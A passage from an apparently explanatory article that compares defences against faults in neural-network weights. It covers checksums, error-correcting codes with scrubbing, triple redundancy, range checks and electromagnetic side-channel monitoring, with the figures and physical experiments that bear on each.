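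A checksum catches a transient fault only if the program checks the copy of the weight that it then multiplies, as RADAR does. Dumont's microcontroller loaded each weight from flash just before using it. If the program had calculated a checksum in a separate pass, it would have read the correct values, and the laser could still have corrupted the weights when the program loaded them again to use them.

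Checking the network's answers, by contrast, can fail to correct persistent errors. Breier and colleagues describe DeepDyve, which uses a small second network to verify the main one. According to Javaheripi and Koushanfar, such a system repeats the task when the networks disagree, then accepts the main network's answer. This removes a transient error, but a persistent one produces the same wrong answer again.

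### Rewriting the memory

An error-correcting code may repair only the copy that it delivers, leaving the wrong bit in memory. If a second flip hits the same word later, the code can no longer repair it. Engineers prevent this by scrubbing: at regular intervals, a circuit reads every word, corrects it and writes it back. If a memory has W words, each suffers flips at an average rate r, and the time between scrubs is T, the rate at which words collect two errors is about

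$$R_{\text{double}} \approx \frac{W r^2 T}{2}$$

If a memory of one million words has 1,000 random flips per day, a double error occurs about every two days with daily scrubbing and about every 48 days with hourly scrubbing.

Scrubbing does not help when one pulse corrupts several bits in the same word. In that case, the device has to reload the weights from an intact copy. Sandia's team proposed doing this regularly for analog weights that drift with radiation dose.

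Wrong weights can also do harm until the next rewrite. Li and colleagues cite an attack designed to get around periodic checks by flipping bits while the network is running.

### Three copies and a vote

With three copies of every weight, a device can use the value on which at least two agree. This is called triple redundancy. If each copy of a bit is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that the vote is wrong is

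$$p_{\text{vote}} = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If one bit in a million is wrong in each of three copies of the weights, a bit-by-bit majority vote gives the wrong value for about three bits in a trillion. If 6% of bits are wrong in each copy, the vote gives the wrong value for about 1% of bits, leaving about 8% of INT8 weights wrong, compared with 39% without the vote.

However, the copies may not fail independently. Breier's pulse corrupted addresses at regular intervals and often left the same byte at each one. Two copies on the same chip could therefore contain the same error and outvote the correct copy. Storing the copies on separate chips would reduce this risk.

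Storing copies of the weights also doesn't protect the arithmetic. A designer can triplicate the multipliers instead, but if all three receive the same wrong weight, they will produce the same wrong result.

Redundancy takes extra computation or hardware, so some designs use it selectively. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), an accelerator for satellites, has a redundancy mode for critical work. This mode reduces faulty runs by 96% but lowers speed by 48% and energy efficiency by 53%. The drop in speed suggests that the mode performs most of the arithmetic twice, not three times. In normal mode, the accelerator is only 5% slower on a common type of layer than a version without protection. The extra circuits increase its area by 15%.

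### Range checks

A range check compares each weight, or each neuron's output, with limits recorded before deployment. In the ResNet-18 chunk that Breier and colleagues describe, the original FP32 weights lay between −1.04 and 0.76. A program could keep any weight within those limits and replace the rest with zero, which would remove every NaN and every weight near 10³⁸.

The program has to test whether a weight lies inside the limits. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a program that only looks for weights above the maximum or below the minimum would miss every NaN.

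A range check misses any wrong value that falls within the allowed range, such as the bytes 00 3C 00 3C, which represent 0.0078 in FP32. The check is also less useful for integer weights, because their format already limits their size. Li and colleagues found that the Bit-Flip Attack mostly picks INT8 weights between −32 and 32 and moves them close to the ends of the INT8 range. Tighter limits would catch many of these changes but would also remove uncorrupted large weights.

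Applying the check to neuron outputs can also catch faults in the arithmetic. In simulation, Gaine's team restored normal accuracy by resetting outputs beyond ±2,048.

Which faults each protection handles depends mainly on where the wrong value is and how long it lasts:

| Protection | Transient fault on a read | Persistent fault | Physical damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted parity | caught, and a new read repairs it | caught, but repair needs a clean copy | caught if the cell returns a wrong bit |
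| Error-correcting code | repairs one bit per word if the check comes after the fault | repairs one bit per word | hides one faulty cell per word, but cannot then repair another flip there |
| Checksum or hash | caught only if the program uses the copy it checked | usually caught in the layers covered | usually caught if a weight reads wrongly |
| Periodic rewriting | missed | repaired at the next rewrite, given a correctable error or clean copy | not repaired |
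| Three copies of the weights | outvoted if it affects only one read | outvoted if two copies are intact | outvoted if two copies are intact |
| Range check | caught if the value is extreme | caught if the value is extreme | caught if the value is extreme |

### Detecting changed weights from radio emissions

The current in a chip varies with the numbers the chip processes, and these variations produce weak radio emissions. In *Resilience Analysis of Electromagnetic Side-channels against Weight Perturbations*, Yilmaz and Keromytis used these emissions to look for changed weights without modifying the device. They held a probe behind two Nvidia graphics cards, a Quadro P400 and a GT710, and recorded the emissions while a network ran. They then compared each signal with recordings from the unaltered network.

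Their main network, based on an older image classifier called AlexNet, detected military aircraft in photographs with 86.5% accuracy. When the researchers set a random 20% of the nodes in each layer to zero, accuracy fell only to about 84%, and the signal changed mainly during the altered layers. When they instead added random noise to part of a layer, accuracy fell as low as 50%, and the signal also changed during later layers.

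The method detected noise in convolutional layers well but often missed small amounts of zeroing there. In fully connected layers, it detected even low rates of zeroing, probably because more weights changed. The signal changes were similar in a ResNet.

These experiments do not show that the method would detect a physical attack. Yilmaz and Keromytis changed the weights in the saved model before running it, and they typically altered several per cent of a layer. But thirteen chosen bit flips in ResNet-18 would alter only about one weight in a million. The method might still detect such an attack if it strongly changed the values in later layers, as the added noise did, but the researchers did not test this.

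This kind of monitoring could reveal persistent faults and physical damage if they change enough of the calculation. It could detect a transient fault only if it recorded the affected inference, and it cannot repair anything.

### Tests with real faults

Since Dumont's remark in 2023, Maji's chip has provided the clearest physical test of a defence built for neural networks. In 2026, Breier and colleagues listed RADAR, HASHTAG and several other methods as countermeasures but did not test them. They could test them without firing another pulse by running the checks in software on the corrupted weights they had already recorded.

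More physical experiments have tested general-purpose protections, with mixed results. Some errors got past the error correction in Huber and Schink's FRAM and in the memory of Google's TPU. The SRAM-based board in Kyoto failed far more often than the flash-based ones, even though it had a repair tool. None of the three experiments compared the same network with and without the protection, so they do not show how much accuracy the protection preserved.
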